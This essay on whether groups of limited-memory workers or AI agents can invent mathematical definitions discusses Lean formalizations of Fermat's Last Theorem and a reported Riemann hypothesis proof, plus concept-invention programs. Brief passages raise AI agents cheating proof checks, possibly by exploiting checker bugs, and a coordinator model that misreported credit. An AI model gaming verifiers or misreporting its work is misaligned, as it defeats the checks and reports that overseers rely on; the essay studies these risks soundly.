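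The project dealt with this by testing the definitions, much as programmers test code. One test was to prove that Ext¹ of two copies of the integers modulo n has exactly n elements. For n = 2, this means there are two ways to build an abelian group from two groups of two elements, and the results are the two groups of four elements that Cayley found. A definition that made every Ext group zero would fail this test. Another test was to prove that Lean's real numbers are a complete ordered field. A reader who sees enough such results can reasonably conclude that the definitions are right without reading their constructions. Separate workers could easily write and check tests like these.

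Such tests are harder to find for very new concepts. Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2012, and they quickly became important in number theory. They are built from pieces that come from certain topological rings. Among other conditions, every element of a particular subring must equal the pth power of an element of that subring plus a multiple of p, where p is a fixed prime. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot wrote the definition in Lean, which took months and thousands of lines because it depends on many earlier definitions and theorems.

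People can test a definition like this by trying it on examples, comparing it with equivalent definitions, or proving the theorems that should follow from it. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard admits that the only perfectoid space they had constructed was the empty one. That example barely tests the definition, which requires every point to lie in a piece of the right kind. The empty space has no points, so it would pass even if the conditions on the rings were wrong. Proving the expected theorems wasn't practical either, since the three estimated in 2019 that formalizing Scholze's results would take many decades of work.

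They did compare equivalent forms of one ingredient, the completion, which fills the gaps in a space as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Mathlib had one general construction of completions and built the real numbers separately, using Cauchy sequences. The three listed a few properties that any completion should have, proved that any two spaces with these properties match, and checked that both constructions have them. Their main evidence for the definition as a whole was that people who knew the subject had followed the published sources. A tree of workers without such people would have had much less reason to trust the result.

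### How formalizing changes the mathematics

The work on perfectoid spaces also generalized an old theorem. Bourbaki had shown when a function defined on part of a space X extends continuously to all of X, provided that the part, A, comes arbitrarily close to every point of X. In Lean, A and X are separate collections, so the statement needs an explicit map from A to X. With the map explicit, Buzzard and his co-authors could consider maps that send different points of A to the same point of X, and the same proof worked almost unchanged.

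The more general theorem let them complete a ring in one step, where Bourbaki needed two. They had first formalized Bourbaki's version and run into difficulties, and they say their annoyance led them to streamline the theory. The new theorem is a small unifying generalization, which a worker could have reached by asking whether the proof needs the map to be one-to-one.

Scholze's proof also became simpler during the Liquid project. It originally relied on a Breen-Deligne resolution, a construction from algebraic topology. Commelin found that the argument used only some of the resolution's properties, and that a simpler, fully explicit construction could replace it. This again came from asking what a proof requires. But Commelin knew condensed mathematics and oversaw the whole formalization, so it isn't clear that a volunteer working on a single lemma would have noticed.

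### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with about £1 million from a British research council. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the funding ends in September 2029, and almost all of the planned route, a modern variant of the original proof, is due to Richard Taylor. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. More than 50 people have contributed, and the blueprint for the first phase alone is 86 pages long. In *Rolling update*, a Zulip thread, Buzzard started posting small tasks that anyone could take (Buzzard, 2025).

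On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete Lean proof, which dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote between 7 and 17 August. The finished version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. During the run, humans directed the agents only with occasional remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and adapted some files from Buzzard's project.

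Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that works much like a blueprint. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that developed it, reports that agents without a shared graph of statements had duplicated one another's work. On Prove2Me, each unit of work is one statement with its eventual proof, and agents use the graph to decide what to attempt next. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents find and reuse results.

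This is the strongest evidence so far that a very long proof can be split into lemmas for workers with limited memory. We can't tell how much of the success was due to the graph, because Anthropic also describes a new system for running the agents and published no controlled comparison. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless treats the platform as the only thing that changed. Unlike HCH workers, the agents also knew a great deal of number theory from their training.

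Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning that show where the work was hard to divide. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others worked on it, which caught several false ones. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months. Another agent had estimated a few days for the lemma, missing the difficulty because it lay in another part of the graph.

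Buzzard compiled the code and looked for ways the agents might have cheated. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 it found, and saw nothing suspicious. He considers the run an extraordinary achievement in formalization that adds nothing to the mathematics. He still owes his funder contributions to mathlib and a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.

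### Can models write definitions for the library?

The agents in the Fermat run also wrote definitions, but proving Fermat's Last Theorem does little to test their quality. The theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and an independent program confirmed that it matched mathlib's version. If an agent had misdefined an object partway through the argument and the proof still went through, the theorem would still be true. The Liquid theorem is different because its statement contains the difficult definitions. The Fermat proof is therefore excellent evidence about dividing a proof into lemmas but weak evidence about choosing concepts.

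Reusing the agents' definitions elsewhere is a harder test. Buzzard thinks the code is now robust enough to build on, since the agents built layer upon layer of it themselves. But Anthropic says most of it is not yet in a form mathlib would accept. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Some of the gap between the agents' code and what mathlib accepts is only stylistic. In a discussion, the mathlib contributors Birkbeck and Dillies (2025) both wanted a model that would clean up code for the library, and Dillies said it would save a lot of reviewing time.

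Other examples from 2026 don't settle the question either. De Moura reports that an AI system wrote over 200,000 lines in two weeks to formalize the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. He also asked Claude Code to prove, without mathlib, that there are infinitely many primes, and it defined its own factorial function. He describes this as inventing the right infrastructure, but Euclid's argument with factorials is in many textbooks, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

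De Moura expects that people will still have to read a formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant. The Fermat agents already did part of that job when they checked one another's statements. They could reject a false lemma by finding a counterexample, as one agent did on the third day with a claim about maps between spaces. But there is no counterexample to a definition of a metric space that leaves out the topology, and reviewers recognize the problem mainly because they have seen what happens when somebody tries to use such a definition.

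## The 2026 machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians long expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, would take new concepts. In March 2026 Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, said that people prized such problems because they were fairly sure a solution needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof tests the premise that some major theorems are out of reach without new concepts more severely than any other result does.

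### What the hypothesis says about primes

When s is larger than 1, the zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p, which is why ζ contains information about primes. Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

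The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 for every other n. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, the proof works with sums like

Λ(1)(y/1 − 1) + Λ(2)(y/2 − 1) + Λ(3)(y/3 − 1) + … , taken over all n up to y.

This sum is close to y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the sum is 9.114 and the formula gives 9.092. For y = 1,000,000, both are about 12.2 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that they differ by at most about 46, or 0.046 times the square root of y. A zero with real part β above 1/2 would make the difference grow like y to the power β instead.

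### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page statement but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he said a written version would be unreadable and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said he had been joking about the draft, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

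Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the files within a day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. They applied four tests from a blog post of the previous week, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which warns that AI-written Lean code proves little until somebody has run such tests. The tests check that the statement is the right one, that the files compile, that the code proves that statement, and that independent programs accept the proof.

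The first test was easy because mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had developed the zeta function there before anyone had a proof to check. In mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then s has real part 1/2. (It excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, just as it sets 1/0 to 0.) If Alpöge had supplied his own zeta function, a mistake in it could have made the theorem trivial. Since he used mathlib's, reviewers could ignore the definitions inside the 17 million lines. They wrote a short file containing only the statement and importing only mathlib, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it. As with the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the certificate therefore doesn't show whether the definitions inside the proof are any good.

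*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the whole proof file of about 62 gigabytes in 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all the files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, but the verdicts came from the checkers.

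Independent checkers mattered more than usual because, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It accepted Alpöge's proof in just over three minutes.

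The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The point about certainty is weak, because several programs written by different people in different languages agree about this proof, which is better evidence than anyone has for the 15,000 pages on finite simple groups. The point about understanding is much stronger, and Alpöge concedes it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard also noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. Mathematicians are in the position of an overseer who can check a model's proof but not its choice of concepts.

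The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains.

### From a sum over primes to a line of zeros

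The online guide divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate is an upper bound on a combination of sums like the one above, each with its main formula subtracted. It keeps the total below roughly the square root of y for every y from Y to Y³ᐟ², for values of Y as large as we like. If Y is 10,000, for example, this range ends at 1,000,000.

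An upper bound is enough because of how zeros affect the sum. A zero β + ti adds a wave whose height grows like y to the power β. If t is 14, the wave completes about ten cycles between 10,000 and 1,000,000. It goes down as often as it goes up, so a ceiling on the total limits the wave's height. If β were above 1/2, the wave would eventually break through the ceiling. (The full argument also has to ensure that other waves don't cancel this one.)

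The last step uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. If ζ has a zero with real part 0.3, it also has one with real part 0.7, which the bound has already excluded. So every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.

A tree of workers could handle this outline easily. People have already checked in Lean that the bound, taken as an assumption, implies the hypothesis, so that step doesn't depend on how anyone proves the bound. All the difficulty is in proving the bound. The guide lists the main tools for this as long chains of "theta lifts", Galois representations that belong to automorphic forms (a generalization of modular forms), and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Wiles combined Galois representations with ideas from Iwasawa theory three decades earlier, and theta lifts are also an established tool.

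### A substitute for differentiation

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's elementary method for the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields.

A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a double zero twice and a triple zero three times. If we can construct a polynomial of degree 30 that has at least a triple zero at every solution of some equation, without knowing the solutions, then the equation has at most ten solutions. Stepanov constructed such polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, around √q for a field with q elements, and got an upper bound close to the true number of solutions.

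Here too an upper bound is enough. The curve y² = x³ − x has seven solutions over the field with 5 elements, not counting the point at infinity. The related curve 2y² = x³ − x has three. Whenever 2 is not a square in the field with q elements, as here, the two numbers add up to 2q (in this case 10), so an upper bound for one curve gives a lower bound for the other.

To show that a polynomial has a triple zero at a point, we check that the polynomial and its first two derivatives are zero there. Nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers in this way, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's substitute for differentiation is a chain of theta lifts. A theta function is a series such as

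1 + 2x + 2x⁴ + 2x⁹ + 2x¹⁶ + … ,

whose exponents are the squares. A theta lift uses a function of this kind to turn one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift plays the part of one more order of multiplicity.

The newsletter thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. He had been combining two ideas in a much simpler "toy setting", and he says he guided the work to the right analogous situation. The simpler case led him and Claude to try chaining theta lifts. Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, although he added, "what else could it be?" The length has a precedent in Stepanov's multiplicities, which are also roughly a square root.

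The question "How long must the chain be?" uses existing vocabulary, and a worker could have received it as a subquestion once somebody had thought of chaining lifts. The choice of setting looks more like a reframing, and by this account a person made it after years of preparing for the problem. But the account is weak evidence about the details, because Alpöge says he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them paraphrases a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense".

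His timeline also starts outside Anthropic, with a determinant related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. The proof was finished by 16 November. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, someone took up an idea others had developed, but here the process took six weeks.

### How an earlier attempt was delegated

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether copies of Claude divided up the work on the November proof. Anthropic has published records of an earlier attempt, in August, that failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new result about the zeros of ζ. In that attempt, one person talked to a single copy of Claude, the coordinator, for 54 hours over three days. According to Anthropic, the coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It started other copies and gave each a written brief with a target, the objects to use, earlier reports to read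 and usually a forecast of the outcome.

The briefs also required a control case, a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. One such function is the sum of 1/(m² + 5n²)ˢ over all pairs of whole numbers m and n except (0, 0). It has much the same symmetry as ζ, but it doesn't split into one factor for each prime. For example, 6 = 1² + 5 × 1², although neither 2 nor 3 has this form. An argument for ζ that would work equally well for this function must be wrong. A worker can apply this test without knowing the rest of the project.

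This is very close to factored cognition. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows one of the copies spending about seven minutes on its brief and the earlier reports, then reaching its first theorem after another 32 minutes of silence. At that rate, even a worker with one hour would have most of it left for new work. But the model had already learned a great deal of number theory in training, so the reports only had to cover what was new. Working through summaries also led to mistakes. People who compared the coordinator's account with the complete logs found two places where it had credited results incorrectly.

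We can't assume that Alpöge worked the same way in November. He describes a long collaboration between one mathematician and a model, and a mathematician who spends six weeks on a problem is not an HCH worker.

### What experts found in an easier proof

The results that OpenAI announced on 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This statement, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, says that the real parts of the zeros of ζ never exceed some fixed number below 1. Experts have already analysed that proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

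OpenAI's first success with a fairly famous problem, in May, followed a similar pattern. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly fewer than 2n pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements that do somewhat better, but he conjectured that the number could never grow like n to a fixed power above 1. The counterexample came from applying existing tools to the question.

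These two results could reflect selection, since AI companies announce the problems their models solve, and those may be the ones that existing concepts happened to fit. Selection is less likely to explain the full Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test.

The quasi-Riemann proof supports the second half of Tao's remark, that such a problem might need only a new connection. This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. In Kitcher's terms, a new connection can change the accepted ways of reasoning without changing the language. If a new connection is enough, a tree of workers has a better chance of solving the problem, because it can try many pairs of known ideas in parallel.

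### Whether the long proof hides a new concept

The full proof may also have succeeded because of a known vocabulary and an enormous search. According to ITHome's Chinese report *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original files. The rest builds its tools, many of which are established theories that mathlib lacked. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses in the classical language of number theory.

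The proof could still contain a new concept even though those hypotheses are stated in classical terms, since old terms can nearly always express a new one. Rubinstein has not proved any of the thirteen hypotheses outright, so an important idea could easily lie in one of them. A chain of √X theta lifts might be such an idea. If number theorists start using such chains on other problems, they will need a definition and a list of basic properties, and the chain will have become a concept in the ordinary way.

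On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter rewrites of the proof. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and the other, which is more readable, has about 300,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the 76,000-line version, and it passed. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything in the original that the final theorems don't use, but that removed at most 8 per cent.

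According to Sernau's description of his method, quoted by ITHome, he wrote out the definitions in full to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed the material into definitions again. This let him simplify across the boundaries between modules. Some parts also needed entirely different arguments, so the old boundaries don't explain all of the reduction in length. Still, the method suggests a risk in dividing proofs among workers who see only their own part. Each file can be correct and contain only material that later files use, while the whole proof is far longer than it needs to be, and no worker who reads one file at a time would notice.

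Sernau's rewrite also took only days, and Claude wrote all of its Lean code and documentation under human direction. A few months earlier, Tao had expected AI to speed up this kind of work, repackaging a proof around better definitions, the least. It is too early to call the rewrite a counterexample. Its shorter code is easy to measure, but when it appeared no mathematician had read it in full, and nobody had shown that its definitions help with any other theorem.

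Experts' expectations were a poor guide to what the problem needed. In mid-October, after the quasi-Riemann result, Tao still thought the full hypothesis required something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date. If experts can't tell whether a problem needs a new concept, they are less likely to reliably choose the right one in advance.

A human proof would make a useful comparison. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a manuscript of about 940 pages on the hypothesis without AI assistance. He shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but he says it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

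## Can the search for a definition be divided into subquestions?

One test is to write down a procedure for finding a definition, run it on a small case, and see which steps need somebody who knows more than a worker does. This is more direct than studying the Riemann hypothesis, where most of what we know about how people chose the concepts comes from one person's recollections. Ought uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task.

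A recipe for finding definitions has to produce candidates and then score them. The first step fails if no question in the old vocabulary leads to a new concept, and the second fails if a concept's value can be seen only by looking across a whole field.

### Four questions about a chessboard

Mathematicians who are stuck on a problem often ask which assumption matters, what every move preserves, what recurs in the failed attempts, and what would make the problem trivial. These questions aren't specific to any field, so a fixed procedure could generate them automatically as subquestions. The mutilated chessboard problem is an easy first test, perhaps too easy, since we already know that colouring the squares solves it.

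To find out which assumption matters, workers can remove other pairs of squares. A 4×4 board has 120 pairs, and a worker can settle each one by trying to cover the remaining squares with seven dominoes. She succeeds for 64 pairs and fails for 56. Another worker, who sees only the list of results, might call two squares "alike" if removing both makes a covering impossible. She would find that squares alike to the same square are alike to each other, so the board splits into two sets of eight. These sets are the black and white squares, which she would have found without being told about colour.

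Asking what every move preserves also works if the recipe specifies that the answer must give each square a number, with the two numbers under any domino adding up to zero. The 8×8 board without its corners has 108 places for a domino, which gives 108 equations in 62 unknowns. If one square gets 1, its neighbours must get −1, their neighbours 1, and so on. Every other solution is a multiple of this one. The numbers on the whole board add up to 2 or −2, but dominoes that don't overlap always cover a total of zero, so they can't cover the board, and the workers have found both the colouring and the proof. Asking what would make the problem trivial leads to the same equations, because the puzzle would reduce to one sum if the numbers under every domino added up to zero.

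So questions in the old vocabulary can produce this concept, but somebody had to choose the form of the answer, and that form doesn't suit every puzzle. For example, one shape is a row of four squares with a fifth square above the second and a sixth below the third. Three of the squares are black and three are white, so the numbers add up to zero, which doesn't show whether dominoes can cover the shape. In fact, three dominoes can't cover it, because the first square in the row and the square above the second can each pair only with the second square, so one of them is always left over.

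A worker who compared the failed attempts could notice this and define the neighbours of a set of squares. Dominoes can't cover a board if some set of squares, no two of them adjacent, has fewer neighbours than members. Philip Hall's theorem of 1935 implies that every board that dominoes can't cover has such a set. In the original puzzle, the 32 squares of one colour have only 30 neighbours.

### Scoring the candidates

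Which of the two concepts is better depends on which common measure of quality we use. Counting colours gives a shorter proof and takes seconds. Counting neighbours covers more cases and has no exceptions, but a worker has to find the right set of squares first. A recipe that kept only the concept with the shortest proof would discard the more general one.

Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a score that depends on length alone. If P is a collection of existing definitions or programs and A is a proposed abstraction, its value is

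U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A).

Suppose an expression of 12 symbols occurs ten times, taking up 120 symbols in total. Defining it takes 12 symbols and each use of the new name takes 2, so the definition saves 120 − 12 − 20 = 88 symbols. If the expression occurs only once, the definition adds 2 symbols, and workers following the recipe should reject it. Workers can count occurrences file by file and add up the results. Asvin G. suggests that "normal subgroup" probably became a named concept in a similar way, because people working on groups kept needing the same hypothesis.

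The search for candidates takes more work. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that finding an abstraction of size c in a collection of size N takes time proportional to N × bᶜ, where b is the effective number of choices at each step. If b is 10 and N is a million, 10¹² steps are enough for definitions of size 6. A thousand times as many workers would reach only size 9 in the same time.

Mathematicians get around this by building definitions on top of one another, so that each layer is small. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in mathlib, at about 600 lines, would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴ if expanded into basic terms. A tree of workers could also search one layer at a time. But if it keeps only definitions that save space immediately, it will discard any layer whose benefit depends on later ones, as it would have done with Cayley's definition of a group in 1854.

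The formula also measures savings only on existing work. Asvin G. lists other marks of a good concept, including that it opens new questions and reveals a shared structure in different fields. For example, V − E + F began as a count for solids such as cubes. For a network that divides a surface with g holes into simple faces, it equals 2 − 2g, so counting corners, edges and faces gives the number of holes. Workers who scored the expression in Euler's day, using only proofs about ordinary solids, could not have counted this use in its favor. The premise that a concept's value shows across a whole field therefore holds in part. Workers can measure some of the value immediately, but the rest depends on mathematics that nobody has done yet.

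### Programs that invent definitions

Douglas Lenat built the best-known early program of this kind, AM, at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with elementary concepts about sets and lists and modified them using heuristics, some of which proposed new concepts while others rated how interesting a concept was. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of heuristics at 243. AM arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes, and at the conjecture that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

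In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM did not match the program, and that some important steps relied on rules written specifically to produce them. The same year Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation of why AM had worked. AM stored concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and small changes to such programs often produce meaningful mathematics. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and their remaining items form equal lists. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. A random edit could produce this test, but only because Lisp suits elementary mathematics. AM's later concepts were further from the original short programs, and it made few interesting discoveries with them.

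Bounded variable addition has a much narrower aim. Norbert Manthey, Marijn Heule and Armin Biere introduced it in 2012 to rewrite a logical formula before a solver starts work. The program looks for clauses that it can replace with fewer clauses by defining a new variable. Suppose ten pigeons may not share one hole. Without a new variable, this takes 45 clauses, one for each pair of pigeons. Of these, 25 pair one of the first five pigeons with one of the last five. A new variable x can mean, roughly, that one of the first five is in the hole. Five clauses make x true if any of the first five is in the hole, and another five keep the last five out if x is true. These ten clauses replace the 25, so the total falls from 45 to 30.

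Nobody has to tell the program what x means, and people sometimes learn from its choices. Bernardo Subercaseaux and Heule were studying how many different numbers are needed to fill an infinite grid so that any two copies of a number k are more than k steps apart. Many of the variables the program added described small regions of the grid, which inspired them to write a better set of definitions by hand. In 2023 they proved that 15 numbers are necessary and sufficient. But the method scores definitions by the length of the problem, which is easy to measure. Cook's definitions for the pigeonhole principle shorten the proof but lengthen the problem, so this score would not lead a program to introduce them.

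Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn the score instead. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. One definition rule puts "there is" in front of a variable. Applied to "y is x times z", it gives "there is a z such that y is x times z", which means x divides y. An outside prover, Z3, tries to prove or disprove the conjectures.

EvoAbstract, the learning method, uses a language model to write short Python programs that rate how interesting each concept is. Each program's ratings guide a 60-second exploration, and the program earns a point for every item the exploration reaches on a fixed list. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The language model then varies the best-scoring programs. Every eight rounds, it also looks for useful pieces of these programs to name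 and reuse as concepts for judging other concepts.

Starting from basic arithmetic, random exploration reached 4.4 items on average. The best hand-written measure, which prefers concepts that take few steps to construct, reached 8.6. EvoAbstract's best programs averaged 24.0, or about 13 per cent of the list. Without the reusable pieces, the average was 22.4. That difference means little, because the results with the pieces varied widely across only four runs. From two other starting points, the version without reusable pieces did better. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the pieces helped early on but later made it hard for the model to produce anything different.

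The explorations produced addition and divisibility from little more than zero and "add one", and primes from basic arithmetic. But by the time primes appeared, so many other concepts had accumulated that primes rarely proved useful. The learned measures also gave too much weight to "equals", which led to many empty statements.

FERMAT supports part of the second premise, because a few general rules applied to old concepts yield important new ones. It doesn't show whether anyone can recognize a good concept in a new field, because the rewards depended on a list of concepts that textbook authors had already chosen. The language model had presumably also seen plenty of number theory in training. A stronger test would be to learn a measure of a concept's quality on number theory and apply it to a subject absent from the model's training data.

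### The Euler characteristic from tables of numbers

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, did not use a list of target concepts. They asked whether two simple agents could find a relation between V − E + F and the Betti numbers, which count holes. The data came from surfaces made of triangles: spheres, doughnuts and, in some experiments, more complicated shapes.

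Two matrices describe each surface. One records which corners each edge joins, and the other records which edges surround each triangle. Let r and s be their ranks, which count how many of their rows are independent. The Betti numbers are then

b₀ = V − r, b₁ = E − r − s, b₂ = F − s.

A triangular pyramid has 4 corners, 6 edges and 4 faces, and both ranks are 3, so its Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1. A doughnut made of 14 triangles has 7 corners and 21 edges. Its ranks are 6 and 13, so its Betti numbers are 1, 2 and 1. The ranks cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, leaving V − E + F.

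The conjecturing agent proposes statements that fit the data. It is rewarded mainly when the system can prove a statement, and slightly for longer statements. The sceptical agent decides how much weight each surface gets and loses when the conjecturing agent succeeds. For instance, it can learn to emphasize doughnuts after a conjecture that holds only for spheres. This is a crude version of the exchange between proofs and counterexamples that Lakatos described.

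In experiments run on an ordinary laptop, the conjecturing agent working alone with randomly chosen settings produced 750 statements, none of which contained V − E + F or b₁. In the full system, which had both agents and rewards for proof, 2.5 per cent of the statements contained V − E + F and 5.7 per cent contained b₁. Only the full system connected the two on the simplest data. Removing either the sceptic or the reward for proof made b₁ less common.

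This result is encouraging for factored cognition. Neither agent has a goal that mentions holes, and neither can do the other's job, but together they find a concept that one of them misses alone. The feedback from proofs is also short, usually just a yes or no.

But the researchers had already done most of the work that mathematicians historically had to do. They supplied the agents with the ranks, the numbers of rows and columns, and the nullities, which are the number of columns minus the rank. One of the nullities is E − r, so the agents could get b₁ from these numbers with a single subtraction. In the simplest experiment, the prover could also assume that b₀ and b₂ were 1. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that representing surfaces by this kind of algebra was a breakthrough, and that their experiments may not fully control for it.

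They nevertheless think they have essentially met a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who wanted to see whether a machine given only Euclid's axioms would rediscover the Euler characteristic. That seems too generous, because Harris's machine would have to make its own constructions and decide what to count, and here people did both. People who knew the answer also picked the important statements out of the output. A tree of workers looking for an unknown concept would have to recognize the few valuable statements among hundreds of others.

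### Passing work from person to person

Ought tried something closer to HCH with people. In its relay experiments, a programmer worked on a hard puzzle for about ten minutes, then left code and notes for a stranger to continue. Relays solved some puzzles, which is mild evidence that people can pass on a half-finished idea through notes. But programming puzzles have definite answers that a computer can check, and most require clever use of known ideas more than a new concept.

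Another of Ought's experiments, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), is more relevant to scoring. Participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Together they could catch some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for short arguments. People seem at least as likely to disagree about whether a definition is promising as about whether a quotation supports a claim about a film.

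The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, where Lean checked each result, is probably the closest thing to a large relay of models. A similar relay for definitions would need another way to check each step.

### How would anyone test a definition?

There is not yet a test of whether the search for a definition can be divided into subquestions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider finding the right definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving conjectures. But they write that "we do not have concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether AI systems can do it, so they tested only proofs. They could recruit 30 experts, send each proof to two or three of them and have grades within days. Nobody can grade a definition that quickly if its value depends on what people do with it over the next 20 years.

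One could adapt the method of Abouzaid and colleagues by asking systems to find a definition that a mathematician has found useful but not yet published. This would reward only the definition the mathematician chose. Colours and neighbour counts both explain the chessboard, and a judge who expected one might mark down the other. A system might also rename a known definition instead of finding a new one. Three of the four systems they tested solved a geometry problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published.

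Hadari and Koberda suggest a better comparison. They call an abstraction developmentally productive if introducing it substantially changes later work, and they propose comparing otherwise similar histories with and without it. In practice, two identical groups of AI agents could work on the same problems, with only one group given the new definition. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a suitable task, in which a system is given equations sampled at random from a large class and asked to find the whole-number solutions or show that it can't be done. If the group with the definition improves faster, the definition probably helped. This experiment is easy to divide among workers, and it measures more than how many symbols a definition saves. It would still miss a definition that mainly helps by leading people to ask different questions.

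Hadari and Koberda propose building many artificial communities, keeping them apart, and seeing which concepts each develops. For a first experiment, they suggest three communities that study finite graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The first must keep an explicit record of examples, conjectures and tentative connections. The second may keep one, and the third mainly searches for formal proofs. Researchers would try to give each community the same computing resources, and would compare their concepts and failures as well as their theorems.

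Hadari and Koberda call a concept a conceptual attractor if it keeps appearing in communities with different starting points. If groups of short-memory workers repeatedly arrived at something like compactness, it would be hard to maintain that choosing such a concept takes one exceptional mind. Hadari and Koberda also allow for attractors that depend on resources. If compactness appeared only in communities whose members could remember a great deal, that would be the first direct evidence that the context limit, rather than poor organization, prevents a tree of workers from finding concepts.

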